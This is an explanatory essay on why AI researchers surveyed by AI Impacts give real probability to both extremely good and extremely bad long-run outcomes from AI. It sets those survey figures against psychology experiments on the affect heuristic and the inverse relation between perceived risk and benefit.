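# Why AI researchers expect both extreme benefits and extreme harms from AI

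## Why expecting both very good and very bad outcomes from AI is puzzling

Many AI researchers expect AI to turn out well for humanity in the long run but also see a real chance of catastrophe. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI journals and conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and that 48% of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

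Similarly, among respondents who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. Both figures come from the five-outcome question. AI Impacts asked respondents to suppose that there will at some point be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run results for humanity: extremely good (such as rapid growth in human flourishing), on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (such as human extinction). A respondent who gives non-trivial probability to both extremes has what can be called a joint expectation.

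Psychologists who study risk might have expected AI researchers to predict either extreme benefits or extreme harms, but not both. According to the affect heuristic, one of the best-known ideas in their field, people judge a thing's risks and benefits from one overall good or bad feeling about it. Someone who likes nuclear power will tend to think it useful and safe, and someone who dislikes it will tend to think it dangerous and not much use. *Risk Perception and Protective Behaviors During the Rise of the COVID-19 Outbreak*, a study of Italy, describes this feeling as a summary of all a person's direct and indirect experience of the hazard. Both judgments derive from that summary, so a more favorable feeling raises the perceived benefit and lowers the perceived risk.

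The resulting pattern, called the inverse relation, is that people judge things to be less risky when they find them more beneficial, and riskier when they find them less beneficial. Fischhoff and collaborators found that people rate motorcycles and nuclear power as high in risk and very low in benefit, and antibiotics and vaccinations as high in benefit and very low in risk. *The inverse relation between risks and benefits* reports that Alhakami and Slovic later linked the pattern to how strongly people feel about each hazard, and that Finucane and co-authors named the affect heuristic. Actual risks and benefits need not follow this pattern. We might even expect them to rise together, since people have little reason to keep a dangerous technology that doesn't benefit them.

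If this idea applies to AI, researchers who feel warmly about the field should assign a high probability to an extremely good outcome and dismiss extinction, while those who dread it should do the reverse. Consistent with this, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) found that perceived risk and perceived benefit of AI were inversely correlated among both experts and the public. The paper suggests that people align the two judgments to avoid ambivalence, the state of holding strong positive and strong negative evaluations of the same thing at once. Yet many of the optimists in the AI Impacts survey seem to be ambivalent in this sense. Whether the two bodies of evidence conflict depends on what each set of numbers measures.

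### What a stated 5% means

A researcher's 5% is a subjective probability, a degree of belief expressed as a number. It isn't an observed frequency, because nobody has a sample of civilizations that built high-level machine intelligence and a count of how many went extinct as a result. A bet is the usual way to interpret such a number, so someone who holds 5% should regard odds of 19 to 1 against as fair. The idea still applies to extinction, although nobody could collect on the bet. Two people with the same information can hold different subjective probabilities without either making an arithmetic mistake. An outsider can check whether one person's numbers are consistent, for instance whether the five outcomes total 100%.

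Some people suspect that respondents unused to probabilities write 5% when they mean something like 0.01%. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that someone with such a tiny chance in mind would more naturally type 0 or 1. Grace adds that many respondents gave 10% or far more, which is hard to explain as a mistaken attempt to express a tiny number. This seems a good answer to the claim that respondents were generally confused, but it doesn't make 5% a precise measurement, and Grace asks readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

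Reports of such surveys also switch between two kinds of average. The mean is the total divided by the number of people, and the median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted. The two are close for most survey items, but not for extinction. The preprint of the same paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives both for a separate item, which asked 1,321 respondents for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The mean was 16.2% and the median 5%. Five invented answers of 0, 1, 5, 10 and 65% would give the same two averages. The middle answer is 5%, and the single answer of 65% raises the mean to 16.2%. Statisticians call a set of answers with such a long tail on one side skewed. Both averages are correct, but "the average researcher says 16%" suggests that most researchers gave an answer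 near 16%, when at least half of them said 5% or less.

AI Impacts asked each person to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Academics' median answers, in that order, were 10, 25, 20, 15 and 5%, which total only 75%. Each median is calculated separately, so the five together need not match any one researcher's answers.

### Correlation over technologies and over people

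A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together along a straight line, on a scale from −1 to +1. At +1, a higher value on one list always goes with a proportionately higher value on the other. At −1, it always goes with a proportionately lower one, and at 0 there is no straight-line tendency. The correlation doesn't depend on how high the numbers are overall, so if everyone in a study raised their risk rating by two points, the correlation between risk and benefit would not change.

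With risk and benefit ratings there is a further choice, which is what the entries on the lists stand for. They can be technologies or they can be people. Suppose three people rate three technologies from 0 to 10 (the numbers are invented):

| | Vaccines | AI | Motorcycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | risk 1, benefit 7 | risk 4, benefit 4 | risk 7, benefit 1 |
| Ben | risk 2, benefit 8 | risk 5, benefit 5 | risk 8, benefit 2 |
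| Chloe | risk 3, benefit 9 | risk 6, benefit 6 | risk 9, benefit 3 |

Within each row, risk goes up as benefit goes down. The same holds for the average ratings of the three technologies, which have an across-hazard correlation of −1. In the AI column, however, people who see more risk also see more benefit. Ana rates AI's risk and benefit 4 and 4, Ben 5 and 5, and Chloe 6 and 6, so the across-person correlation is +1. Both correlations can hold because the first compares technologies and the second compares people. Chloe ranks the technologies just as Ana does but gives higher ratings, either because she thinks all of them matter more or because she tends to use bigger numbers. Pooling all nine pairs gives a correlation of −0.8, which doesn't show the positive relation within the columns.

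Real studies give less tidy results, but they report both kinds of correlation, and the sizes differ a good deal. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compared ratings of dozens of statements about what AI might do and found a correlation of about −0.52 between risk and benefit across the statements. The correlation across people for a single activity tends to be weak. *Risk, Benefit, and Moderators of the Affect Heuristic*, a study of unlawful file sharing, found −0.15 for music and −0.20 for eBooks, and cites an average of −0.12 from Finucane and co-authors, with values from −0.44 to slightly above zero. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of ratings that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for, which is 27% for the AI statements and between 1 and 2% for Finucane's average. The studies differ in too many ways for a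 fair comparison. Still, averaging over many raters removes the differences between raters like Ana and Chloe, so an across-hazard correlation computed on averages will often look stronger for that reason alone.

A figure measured in the public also may not apply to AI researchers. *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception* (Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues, 2020) found the inverse correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit whether people judged the two together or separately. But the strength of the correlation varied with cognitive ability, mainly with cognitive reflection, the tendency to check a first intuitive answer.

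This makes the combination of expectations somewhat less puzzling. The five-outcome question is about one technology, so its answers can only show a correlation across people. The most quoted examples of the inverse relation, such as vaccines versus motorcycles, compare different hazards. Researchers could judge vaccines, AI and motorcycles exactly as the affect heuristic predicts, even if those most excited about AI were also the most afraid of it.

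### Three questions that the survey figures run together

When people say that AI researchers expect both extremes, they may have any of three claims in mind.

The weakest version of the claim is that the group's average answer includes both extremes. In 2023 the median was 10% for extremely good outcomes and 5% for extremely bad ones. We can't infer from this what any one researcher expects. If half the field were certain of flourishing and the other half certain of extinction, the mean answer would be 50% for each, but nobody would expect both. Some researchers do in fact give one-sided answers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found that 11% of respondents to a 2019 survey put all of their probability on the two good outcomes and none on neutral or bad ones.

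A stronger claim is that individual researchers hold both expectations. Grace and colleagues report that 64% of respondents gave a non-zero probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, though an answer of 1% for each is enough to count. The better-known figure of 48% is the share of optimists who gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. It sets no minimum for extremely good ones, so it would include an optimist who put 95% on "on balance good", 5% on "extremely bad" and nothing on "extremely good". The summary figures don't show how many researchers give substantial probability to both extremes, but they do set a minimum. Some 58% of respondents gave at least 5% to extremely bad outcomes, and a median of 10% for extremely good outcomes means that at least half gave those 10% or more. At least 8% of all respondents must therefore be in both groups, and the true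 share could be much higher.

The affect heuristic bears on whether researchers who give more probability to one extreme give less to the other. Neither the group averages nor the fact that each researcher gives some probability to both extremes can show whether this is true. Suppose three researchers put 10, 20 and 30% on the extremely good outcome. If they put 5, 10 and 15% on the extremely bad one, in that order, the correlation is +1. If they instead put 15, 10 and 5% on it, the correlation is −1. In both cases the averages are 20% for the good outcome and 10% for the bad one, and every researcher gives at least 5% to each.

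Only this last comparison tests an inverse relation directly. The affect heuristic describes how judgments of benefit and risk move in opposite directions, which still allows someone to expect both. Warm feelings about AI might lead a researcher to lower their estimate of the chance of extinction from 15% to 5%, but that researcher would still be an optimist who takes extinction seriously. The suggestion that people resolve their ambivalence does bear on whether individual researchers hold both expectations, but only loosely, because it sets no threshold for when ambivalence counts as resolved. A 5% estimate for extinction could be unresolved ambivalence or what remains after someone has mostly resolved it.

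*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that AI Impacts has published the full anonymized responses, so anyone can compute the correlation between the probabilities respondents gave to extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Interpreting it is harder because each respondent's five answers must total 100%. A higher probability for one outcome leaves less for the rest, which pushes the correlation downward even among people with no feelings about AI.

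### What depends on the answer

Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are now discussed outside academia. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10%, after a colleague had resigned and accused the company of recklessness (McGreevy, 2026, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, Fox Business). People who hear such an estimate have to decide how much of it reflects judgment about the technology and how much reflects mood.

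A critic who thinks researchers' forecasts mostly reflect mood could explain either a negative or a positive correlation between expecting extreme benefits and expecting extreme harms. If researchers with high extinction estimates tend to see little good in AI, a general dislike of AI could be producing both answers. If researchers who expect one extreme also tend to expect the other, the critic could say that a different feeling, such as awe at the technology or excitement at living in decisive times, inflates both estimates.

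Defenders of the estimates can also explain either result. They can point to the optimists who still give extinction a probability of 5% or more, and argue that people who were just voting for or against AI would not answer like that. If estimates of good and bad outcomes proved to be negatively correlated after all, defenders could reply that they should be, because someone with good reasons to think advanced AI will be hard to control should consider disaster more likely and flourishing less likely, regardless of how they feel about AI.

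How much this matters depends on how people use the numbers. AI Impacts uses them modestly, to correct the common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. That requires only that the answers be sincere. A government that uses 5% in a cost-benefit calculation also needs the figure to be roughly right, so an estimate that mostly reflects a feeling would not be good enough. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a different objection, from critics of effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources and has come to rank AI among the threats to humanity's existence. They argue that speculative scenarios draw attention away from harm AI already does, through discrimination and through damage to privacy and labor rights. This objection concerns priorities rather than psychology, so it would remain even if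 every researcher had considered their 5% perfectly.

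## What AI researchers have answered since 2012

AI researchers have answered the five-outcome question in at least four surveys, in 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2023. Experts also answered a similar question in 2012 and 2013. The 2023 survey is by far the largest and seems to be the newest with published results. AI Impacts ran another in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still described its results as "coming soon". AI changes quickly, and the most detailed data on what researchers expect is about three years old.

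### How the 2023 survey worked

Grace and colleagues tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. From these they got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. In a pilot, a small group offered $50 responded at a much higher rate than one offered nothing, so the team offered $50 to everyone. They told invitees only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, which gave people with strong views on AI risk less reason to join in or stay away. A 2025 survey by O'Donovan and co-authors had 53% more respondents, but AI Impacts puts its response rate at 4%.

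Most questions in the survey went to a random subset of respondents, but the five-outcome question went to all of them. Everyone who reached it had to answer before continuing, so it has 2,704 answers.

Respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, so each probability they gave is conditional on that. If a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone ever builds such machines, and answers 10% for "extremely bad", her overall probability of an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence is 5%. The question also sets no date for the effect on humanity beyond "in the long run", which could mean fifty years or a thousand.

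The labels are also open to interpretation. Only the two extremes come with an example, and a respondent could have used "extremely bad" for a permanent worldwide dictatorship. Grace and colleagues think most respondents probably had extinction or something similarly permanent in mind, because the answers were close to those on separate questions about extinction.

### How the 2023 answers were spread

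The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 9%, against a median of 5%. From the shares that Grace and colleagues report, we can work out roughly how these answers were distributed:

| Probability of an extremely bad outcome | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Under 5% | 42% |
| 5% to under 10% | 20% |
| 10% to under 25% | 28% |
| 25% or more | 10% |

The most worried tenth of respondents gave 25% or more, so they account for at least 2.5 points of the 9% mean. The mean of the other respondents is still substantial, because nearly half of all respondents gave between 5 and 25%.

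Grace and colleagues also plot 800 randomly selected answers, one bar per person, in order of overall optimism. Some people expect almost nothing but good, some expect almost nothing but harm, and a great many expect a mixture. They conclude from this variety that a single scale from optimism to pessimism can't represent researchers' views, and that there isn't strong evidence, understood by all experts, that makes catastrophe either certain or implausible. The second conclusion seems right, because the answers should cluster if such evidence existed and everyone understood it. But the answers would also vary widely if good evidence existed and most researchers had never looked at it, and only about 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

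### How many researchers expect both extremes

Many respondents to the 2023 survey were both optimistic about AI and worried about extinction. Of the 68.3% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones (the net optimists), 48.4% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. These optimists were about 33% of all respondents. In the whole sample, 57.8% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so net optimists made up about 57% of that group.

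Net pessimists and respondents who thought good and bad outcomes equally likely together made up 31.7% of the sample. About 78% of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 48% of the optimists, who made up the rest.

Part of this gap comes from how Grace and colleagues define the groups, so it would exist to some degree even without the inverse relation, in which people who like AI discount its dangers. A net optimist is someone who gives the two good outcomes a higher total probability than the two bad ones. Anyone who gives extinction 50% or more therefore can't be an optimist, however they feel about AI. The probabilities must also total 100% (the sum constraint), which limits optimists' answers further. A respondent who puts 70% on the good outcomes and 20% on neutral has only 10% left for both bad ones, and may well put most of that on "on balance bad".

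The net pessimists' answers are just as mixed, with 58.6% giving an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. Most pessimists, then, hadn't ruled out an extremely good future. This figure doesn't establish the stronger claim by Grace and colleagues that many people who put high probabilities on bad outcomes also put high probabilities on good ones. A pessimist who answers 5% for flourishing and 60% for extinction counts towards the 58.6%, but few people would call 5% a high probability.

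Since 64% of researchers gave both extremes a non-zero probability, the other 36% gave zero to at least one. This group includes people who dismissed extinction, people who dismissed flourishing, and people who expected AI's long-run effect to be modest and dismissed both. Neither "optimist" nor "pessimist" describes the last of these well. Someone who literally meant zero should accept a bet against that outcome at any odds. Many of the zeros are probably small probabilities that respondents rounded down.

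These shares also give a benchmark for checking whether respondents who assign a higher probability to one extreme tend to do the same for the other. Suppose, in line with the median, that exactly half of the respondents gave an extremely good outcome 10% or more. If those respondents were no more or less likely than the rest to give an extremely bad outcome 5% or more, about 29% of all respondents (half of 57.8%) would have done both. The true figure could be anywhere from 8 to 50%. Because the sum constraint pushes this figure down, a result well above 29% would be strong evidence that the two expectations go together, while a result somewhat below 29% would be harder to interpret. A simple count of the anonymized answers would give the true figure.

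Their comparison of demographic groups offers a small hint that people may differ in how dramatic they expect AI's effects to be, and not just in whether they expect good or harm. Women generally expected less extreme outcomes than men did, in both directions. If this difference reflects lower probabilities for both extremes, it raises the correlation between the two probabilities across people, because women are then more likely to have given two low answers and men two high ones. The effect can't be large, since only around one in ten of the researchers were women. Seniority made little difference to the probability of an extremely bad outcome, but respondents who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities.

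### The earlier surveys

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller ran the 2012–13 survey. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Müller, 2025), a chapter first published in 2016, includes the letter they sent to one of their groups, the 100 most cited people in AI. In it, they asked recipients to spend a few minutes answering four multiple-choice questions, even if they thought the exercise "futile or misguided". They also said the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Recipients could guess from the title that Bostrom and Müller took the dangers seriously. AI Impacts later tried to keep this kind of cue out of its own invitations.

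Respondents put the chance that advanced machine intelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. Machine learning researchers were later less pessimistic. In 2019, the best comparison, their mean probabilities were 16% for "on balance bad" and 7% for "extremely bad", or 23% together. The two surveys recruited such different people that this difference doesn't show that experts became less worried between 2013 and 2019.

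AI Impacts and its collaborators began their own series of surveys in 2016 with researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The median respondent gave a 20% chance to an extremely good outcome and 5% to an extremely bad one, with 20% for "more or less neutral" and 10% for "on balance bad".

Another team ran the 2019 survey, inviting 2,652 people who had published at the same two conferences in 2018. Of these, 524 took part, or about 20%. The median probabilities, from best outcome to worst, were 20, 27, 16, 10 and 2%. At least half of the respondents therefore gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 2% or less, and at most half can have given it 5% or more, compared with 58% in 2023. *Forecasting AI Progress* gives a mean of 18% for the neutral outcome. Together with the 23% for the two bad outcomes, this leaves 59% for the two good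 ones, so the average respondent thought good outcomes were more than twice as likely as bad ones. The paper suggests that the 11% who gave good outcomes a 100% probability may have been overconfident.

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts repeated its survey with a random half of the previous year's NeurIPS and ICML authors, because another survey was using the other half. It received 738 responses, a 17% response rate, and 559 people answered the five-outcome question. The median probabilities for the two extreme outcomes were the same as in the 2023 survey. The mean probability for an extremely bad outcome was 14%, the highest of the three surveys discussed here that have a mean for it, and 48% of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance.

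The table below puts the surveys side by side. Percentages in the last two columns are medians unless marked otherwise.

| Survey | Whom the team invited | Responses | Extremely good | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Several groups of experts, including the 100 most cited people in AI | – | – | About one in three, including "bad" |
| 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | Rate somewhat above 15% | 20% | 5% |
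| 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 524 (20%) | 20% | 2% (mean 7%) |
| 2022 | Random half of NeurIPS and ICML authors | 738 (17%) | 10% | 5% (mean 14%) |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 (15%) | 10% | 5% (mean 9%) |

The rows for 2016, 2022 and 2023 are the easiest to compare, because almost all of the 2023 questions were identical to those in the two earlier surveys, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The 2019 survey offered the same five outcomes, but its results concern "human/high-level machine intelligence", which respondents may have understood slightly differently. The change from two venues to six in 2023 doesn't seem to have mattered, because the NeurIPS and ICML authors that year had very similar opinions to the full sample.

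### What changed between surveys

The clearest change is that researchers became less hopeful about an extremely good outcome. The median probability they gave it was 20% in both 2016 and 2019, and 10% in both 2022 and 2023. If the 2019 survey is comparable, the drop came after 2019. Over the same years, the median for an extremely bad outcome fell from 5% to 2%, then returned to 5%.

As their great hopes faded, researchers may have come to expect more ordinary harm. The median probability for "on balance bad" was 10% in 2016 and 2019, and 15% among academics in 2023. This rise only roughly fits the affect heuristic. If researchers' feelings about AI had cooled, their estimates for the worst outcome should presumably have risen too, but they didn't. Some of the rise could also be due to the requirement that the probabilities add up to 100%.

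Grace and colleagues report that the share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three years, so the rise doesn't seem to have happened because researchers thought such an outcome more likely. They may have become more worried about lesser harms, or just more used to hearing safety discussed as a respectable subject.

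From 2022 to 2023, the mean probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. This happened even though researchers had several reasons to grow more alarmed in those fourteen months. OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and two open letters about AI safety attracted many signatures and a lot of publicity. Respondents also came to expect high-level machine intelligence much sooner, with the year by which they gave it a 50% chance moving from 2060 to 2047. Grace and colleagues describe a slight fall in the mean probability of extreme outcomes generally, good or bad. If researchers came to see both extremes as less likely, the change looks more like a move towards the middle than an inverse relation between the two.

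The fall in the mean from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023 may not show that researchers became less worried. The medians for the two extremes didn't move, so the mean fell because fewer people gave high answers. Answers to the separate extinction questions also hardly changed, though we would expect them to fall if researchers had become less worried about extinction. About a quarter of the 2022 respondents never answered the five-outcome question, compared with 3% in 2023. Many of that quarter had probably already left the survey, and if they were less worried than those who stayed, the 14% was too high. The mean in the 2019 survey was 7%, so 2022 looks more like an unusual year than the start of a decline.

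All of these comparisons are also between different sets of people. The 2019 team did question 49 researchers who had taken part in 2016, but *Forecasting AI Progress* compares their answers about when they expected high-level machine intelligence. Their combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, yet the team found no significant difference on average when it tested for changes within individuals. A small group's combined forecast can therefore shift by 14 years without a clear change in its members' views, and a shift of a few percentage points between separate samples deserves at least as much caution.

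### Surveys that ask for a single answer

Most other surveys of AI experts have each person choose one answer, so they can't show whether someone expects both extreme benefits and extreme harms. Grace and colleagues describe a 2023 survey in which 216 computer science professors said how they felt about where "we will land with AI in the end". 20% were extremely optimistic and 52% somewhat optimistic, while 15% were somewhat pessimistic and 2% extremely pessimistic. The 72% who were optimistic is close to the 68% of net optimists in the AI Impacts survey. But a professor who expected things to go well and also gave extinction a 10% chance would have had to pick a single label, most likely "somewhat optimistic", and the results would not have shown the 10%.

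In a 2022 survey of people who had published at computational linguistics conferences, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Newspapers could report the professors' answers as optimism and the linguists' as fear, although many individuals might have given both answers. Only 327 of the 6,323 people in the linguistics survey's target population took part, so the 36% represents its field less reliably than the AI Impacts figures represent theirs.

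More recent surveys have covered related topics. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes LEAP, a regular survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters. In April and May 2026, LEAP included a question about AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years. Someone who expects two good decades in America followed by a global disaster could answer this question very differently from the five-outcome question.

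Researchers may also have become more in favor of slowing AI down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, when AI Impacts asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace and 38% a faster one. Some of the increase could come from the wording, because the 2023 question asked which pace would make respondents most optimistic, not whether the leading developers should slow down or stop.

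## Experiments on the link between perceived risk and perceived benefit

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff and four co-authors asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, to judge 30 activities and technologies. Some judged only how much each one benefits society, and others judged only the risk of dying from it. Across all 30, Fischhoff and his co-authors found little systematic relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit. Later papers often cite the study as early evidence that the two are inversely related, and several of the hazards do fit that pattern.

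Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study 35 years later with 83 Americans online and got much the same result. Participants gave the least risky or least beneficial item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so 20 meant twice as risky or twice as beneficial. The published average risk and benefit scores for the 30 hazards are almost unrelated, with a correlation of about +0.06. The table below sorts eight of the hazards by whether their scores were above or below average, with the benefit score first and the risk score second.

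| | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Higher benefit** | Vaccinations (70, 20), antibiotics (62, 20) | Police work (61, 54), nuclear power (58, 64) |
| **Lower benefit** | Food coloring (17, 17), spray cans (18, 23) | Handguns (26, 77), smoking (13, 56) |

If the inverse relation held throughout, nearly every hazard would be in the top left or bottom right cell. Nuclear power had an above-average benefit score and the second-highest risk score on the list. The public can evidently see a technology as both very useful and very dangerous.

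Alhakami and Slovic (1994) later found stronger evidence of an inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit. In *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, they measured the relation in two ways and found it robust. They also linked it to how much a person liked or disliked each activity or technology overall.

This link to liking became the basis of the affect heuristic. *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) defines affect as a feeling of goodness or badness, conscious or not, that marks something as positive or negative. Such reactions are fast and automatic. For example, most people have a pleasant reaction to the word "treasure" before they think of any particular treasure.

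### How risk and benefit might be related in the world

Paul Slovic and his collaborators expected actual risks and benefits to rise together, so they thought the inverse relation needed a psychological explanation. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) argue in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that very beneficial activities can be dangerous or safe, but activities with little benefit are unlikely to be dangerous, because society would ban them if they were. This would leave the bottom right cell of the table above empty.

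A simple calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose that each hazard counts as either high or low in risk and in benefit, that society bans every hazard with high risk and low benefit, and that equal numbers of hazards remain in the other three categories. Half of the high-benefit hazards would then be high in risk and none of the low-benefit ones would be, so the correlation between actual risk and actual benefit would be +0.5.

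According to Slovic, risk and benefit tend to be positively related in the world but negatively related in people's minds. The positive relation is a hypothesis. Finucane and colleagues didn't measure actual risks and benefits, and smoking has persisted despite being dangerous and offering little benefit. The hypothesis also depends on society having had time to reject things whose risks outweigh their benefits. It gives us little reason to expect a positive relation for high-level machine intelligence, which society hasn't yet had the chance to try or reject.

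### Rating hazards against the clock

Participants in Alhakami and Slovic's study might have relied on calculation instead of feeling, weighing each hazard's risks against its benefits and reporting the net result on both scales. To separate these explanations, Finucane and colleagues put some people under time pressure. Weighing risks against benefits takes longer than having a feeling, so if feelings produce the inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit, time pressure should strengthen it.

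Fifty-four first-year psychology students at the University of Western Australia rated 23 items, including cars, chemical plants and cigarettes, for their risk and benefit to Australian society, on scales from 1 to 7. Each student rated all the items on one scale before starting on the other. For 28 students, a clock on the screen ran down in 5.2 seconds, after which the computer beeped until they answered. The other 26 had no time limit.

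Finucane and colleagues calculated the correlation between risk and benefit in three ways:

| Correlation between risk and benefit | With the clock | Without the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Across hazards, using the group's average ratings | −0.80 | −0.75 |
| Across hazards, separately for each student (mean) | −0.45 | −0.33 |
| Across students, separately for each hazard (mean) | −0.37 | −0.12 |

All three correlations were more strongly negative under time pressure, as the affect heuristic predicts. This happened even though haste should also make answers more random, which would normally bring a correlation closer to zero.

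The correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit across students, which is the relevant one for AI surveys, changed the most. It was more strongly negative under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 with time pressure and +0.07 without, and for nuclear power plants it was −0.30 and −0.07. Each group had fewer than 30 students, so the figure for any single item is very imprecise.

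This experiment provides only suggestive evidence. The difference in the middle row approached statistical significance but didn't reach it. The time pressure was also mild, since students with the clock took about 4.4 seconds per risk rating and students without it took about 5.5. Because even the unhurried group gave quick impressions, we can't tell from this experiment whether the remaining −0.12 would persist if students thought about a single technology for several minutes.

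### Telling people about only the risk or only the benefit

In their second experiment, Finucane and colleagues tried to change people's feelings directly. Someone who reads that nuclear power is safe should feel better about it and then judge it more beneficial, even without reading anything about its benefits. A purely analytic reader, in contrast, should not change their benefit rating.

The team recruited 213 students at the University of Oregon and asked them to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales. Each student then read a short text about each technology. Depending on the group, all three texts described high risk, low risk, high benefit or low benefit. The high-benefit text on nuclear power, for example, described how it reduces dependence on imported oil and didn't mention safety. The students then rated both risk and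 benefit again.

After reading that nuclear power is low in risk, students lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02. There were 12 such comparisons, one for each combination of three technologies and four kinds of text. In ten of them, the rating that the text hadn't addressed moved in the predicted direction. Both exceptions involved texts about low benefit.

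The effect was less consistent in individuals than it appears from the averages. Finucane and colleagues counted 657 occasions on which a student read a text. The text changed the rating it was meant to change on only 331 of these, about half. Within those 331, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time, moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time, and otherwise stayed the same. Over all 657 occasions, the predicted change appeared in 34% and the opposite change in 22%.

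When students changed their minds about one attribute, they were about twice as likely to change the other in the predicted direction as in the opposite one. But more than half the time they didn't make the predicted change. Many people seem able to learn that a technology is safer than they thought without deciding that it is also more useful.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this second experiment with a much larger sample of 776 people in the United States and 776 in the United Kingdom. They registered their plans in advance, used the original texts, and added a statistical analysis that accounts for each person rating three technologies. The table shows the average change in the rating (risk or benefit) that the text did not address.

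| What participants read | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit rating falls | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit rating rises | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk rating falls | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk rating rises | −0.14 |

The replication succeeded for three of the four kinds of text. The shift was modest, at 0.6 to 1 point on a 10-point scale, but each participant had read only a short text about each technology. We can be fairly confident that information about a technology's risk changes how beneficial people judge it to be, and that evidence that a technology has large benefits makes it seem less risky.

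Reading that a technology had low benefits considerably lowered people's ratings of its benefits, but it didn't make them think the technology was riskier. Efendic and colleagues suggest two explanations. Learning that something isn't very useful may arouse little feeling. Or people may know that useless things are rarely dangerous, for the reason Finucane and colleagues gave, and this knowledge may cancel out the effect of their cooler feelings. If the second explanation is right, people's judgments reflect some knowledge of the world as well as their feelings.

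### Separate raters and cognitive ability

Skagerlund and colleagues tested whether the inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit arises because people who rate both try to make their answers look consistent. They had 575 Swedes aged 19 to 35 rate 64 everyday activities. One group rated both risk and benefit, a second only risk, and a third only benefit. The correlation across activities was −0.85 when the same people gave both ratings and −0.86 when different people gave them, so a wish to look consistent can't be the main explanation.

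It's less clear that these correlations measure the affect heuristic. The list included taking cocaine, taking ecstasy and shoplifting, along with reading, eating a salad and drinking water. People can judge cocaine to be more dangerous and less beneficial than water without relying on a feeling. The choice of activities may help explain why Fox-Glassman and Weber's ratings, which also came from separate groups, showed almost no correlation. Skagerlund and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.35 among recreational activities alone.

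A second study, with 41 university students, looked at differences between people. Each student's correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit was calculated over the 64 activities. These correlations averaged −0.54 and ranged from −0.04 to −0.86. The students also took other tests, including three puzzles, each designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

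Students who solved more of these puzzles tended to show a weaker inverse relation, as we would expect if they were better at questioning their first reaction. This link was still significant after Skagerlund and colleagues controlled for general intelligence, but barely (*p* = 0.043). Similar links with numeracy and arithmetic disappeared. With three checks and only 41 students, one result at this level could easily be due to chance, and Skagerlund and colleagues advise caution.

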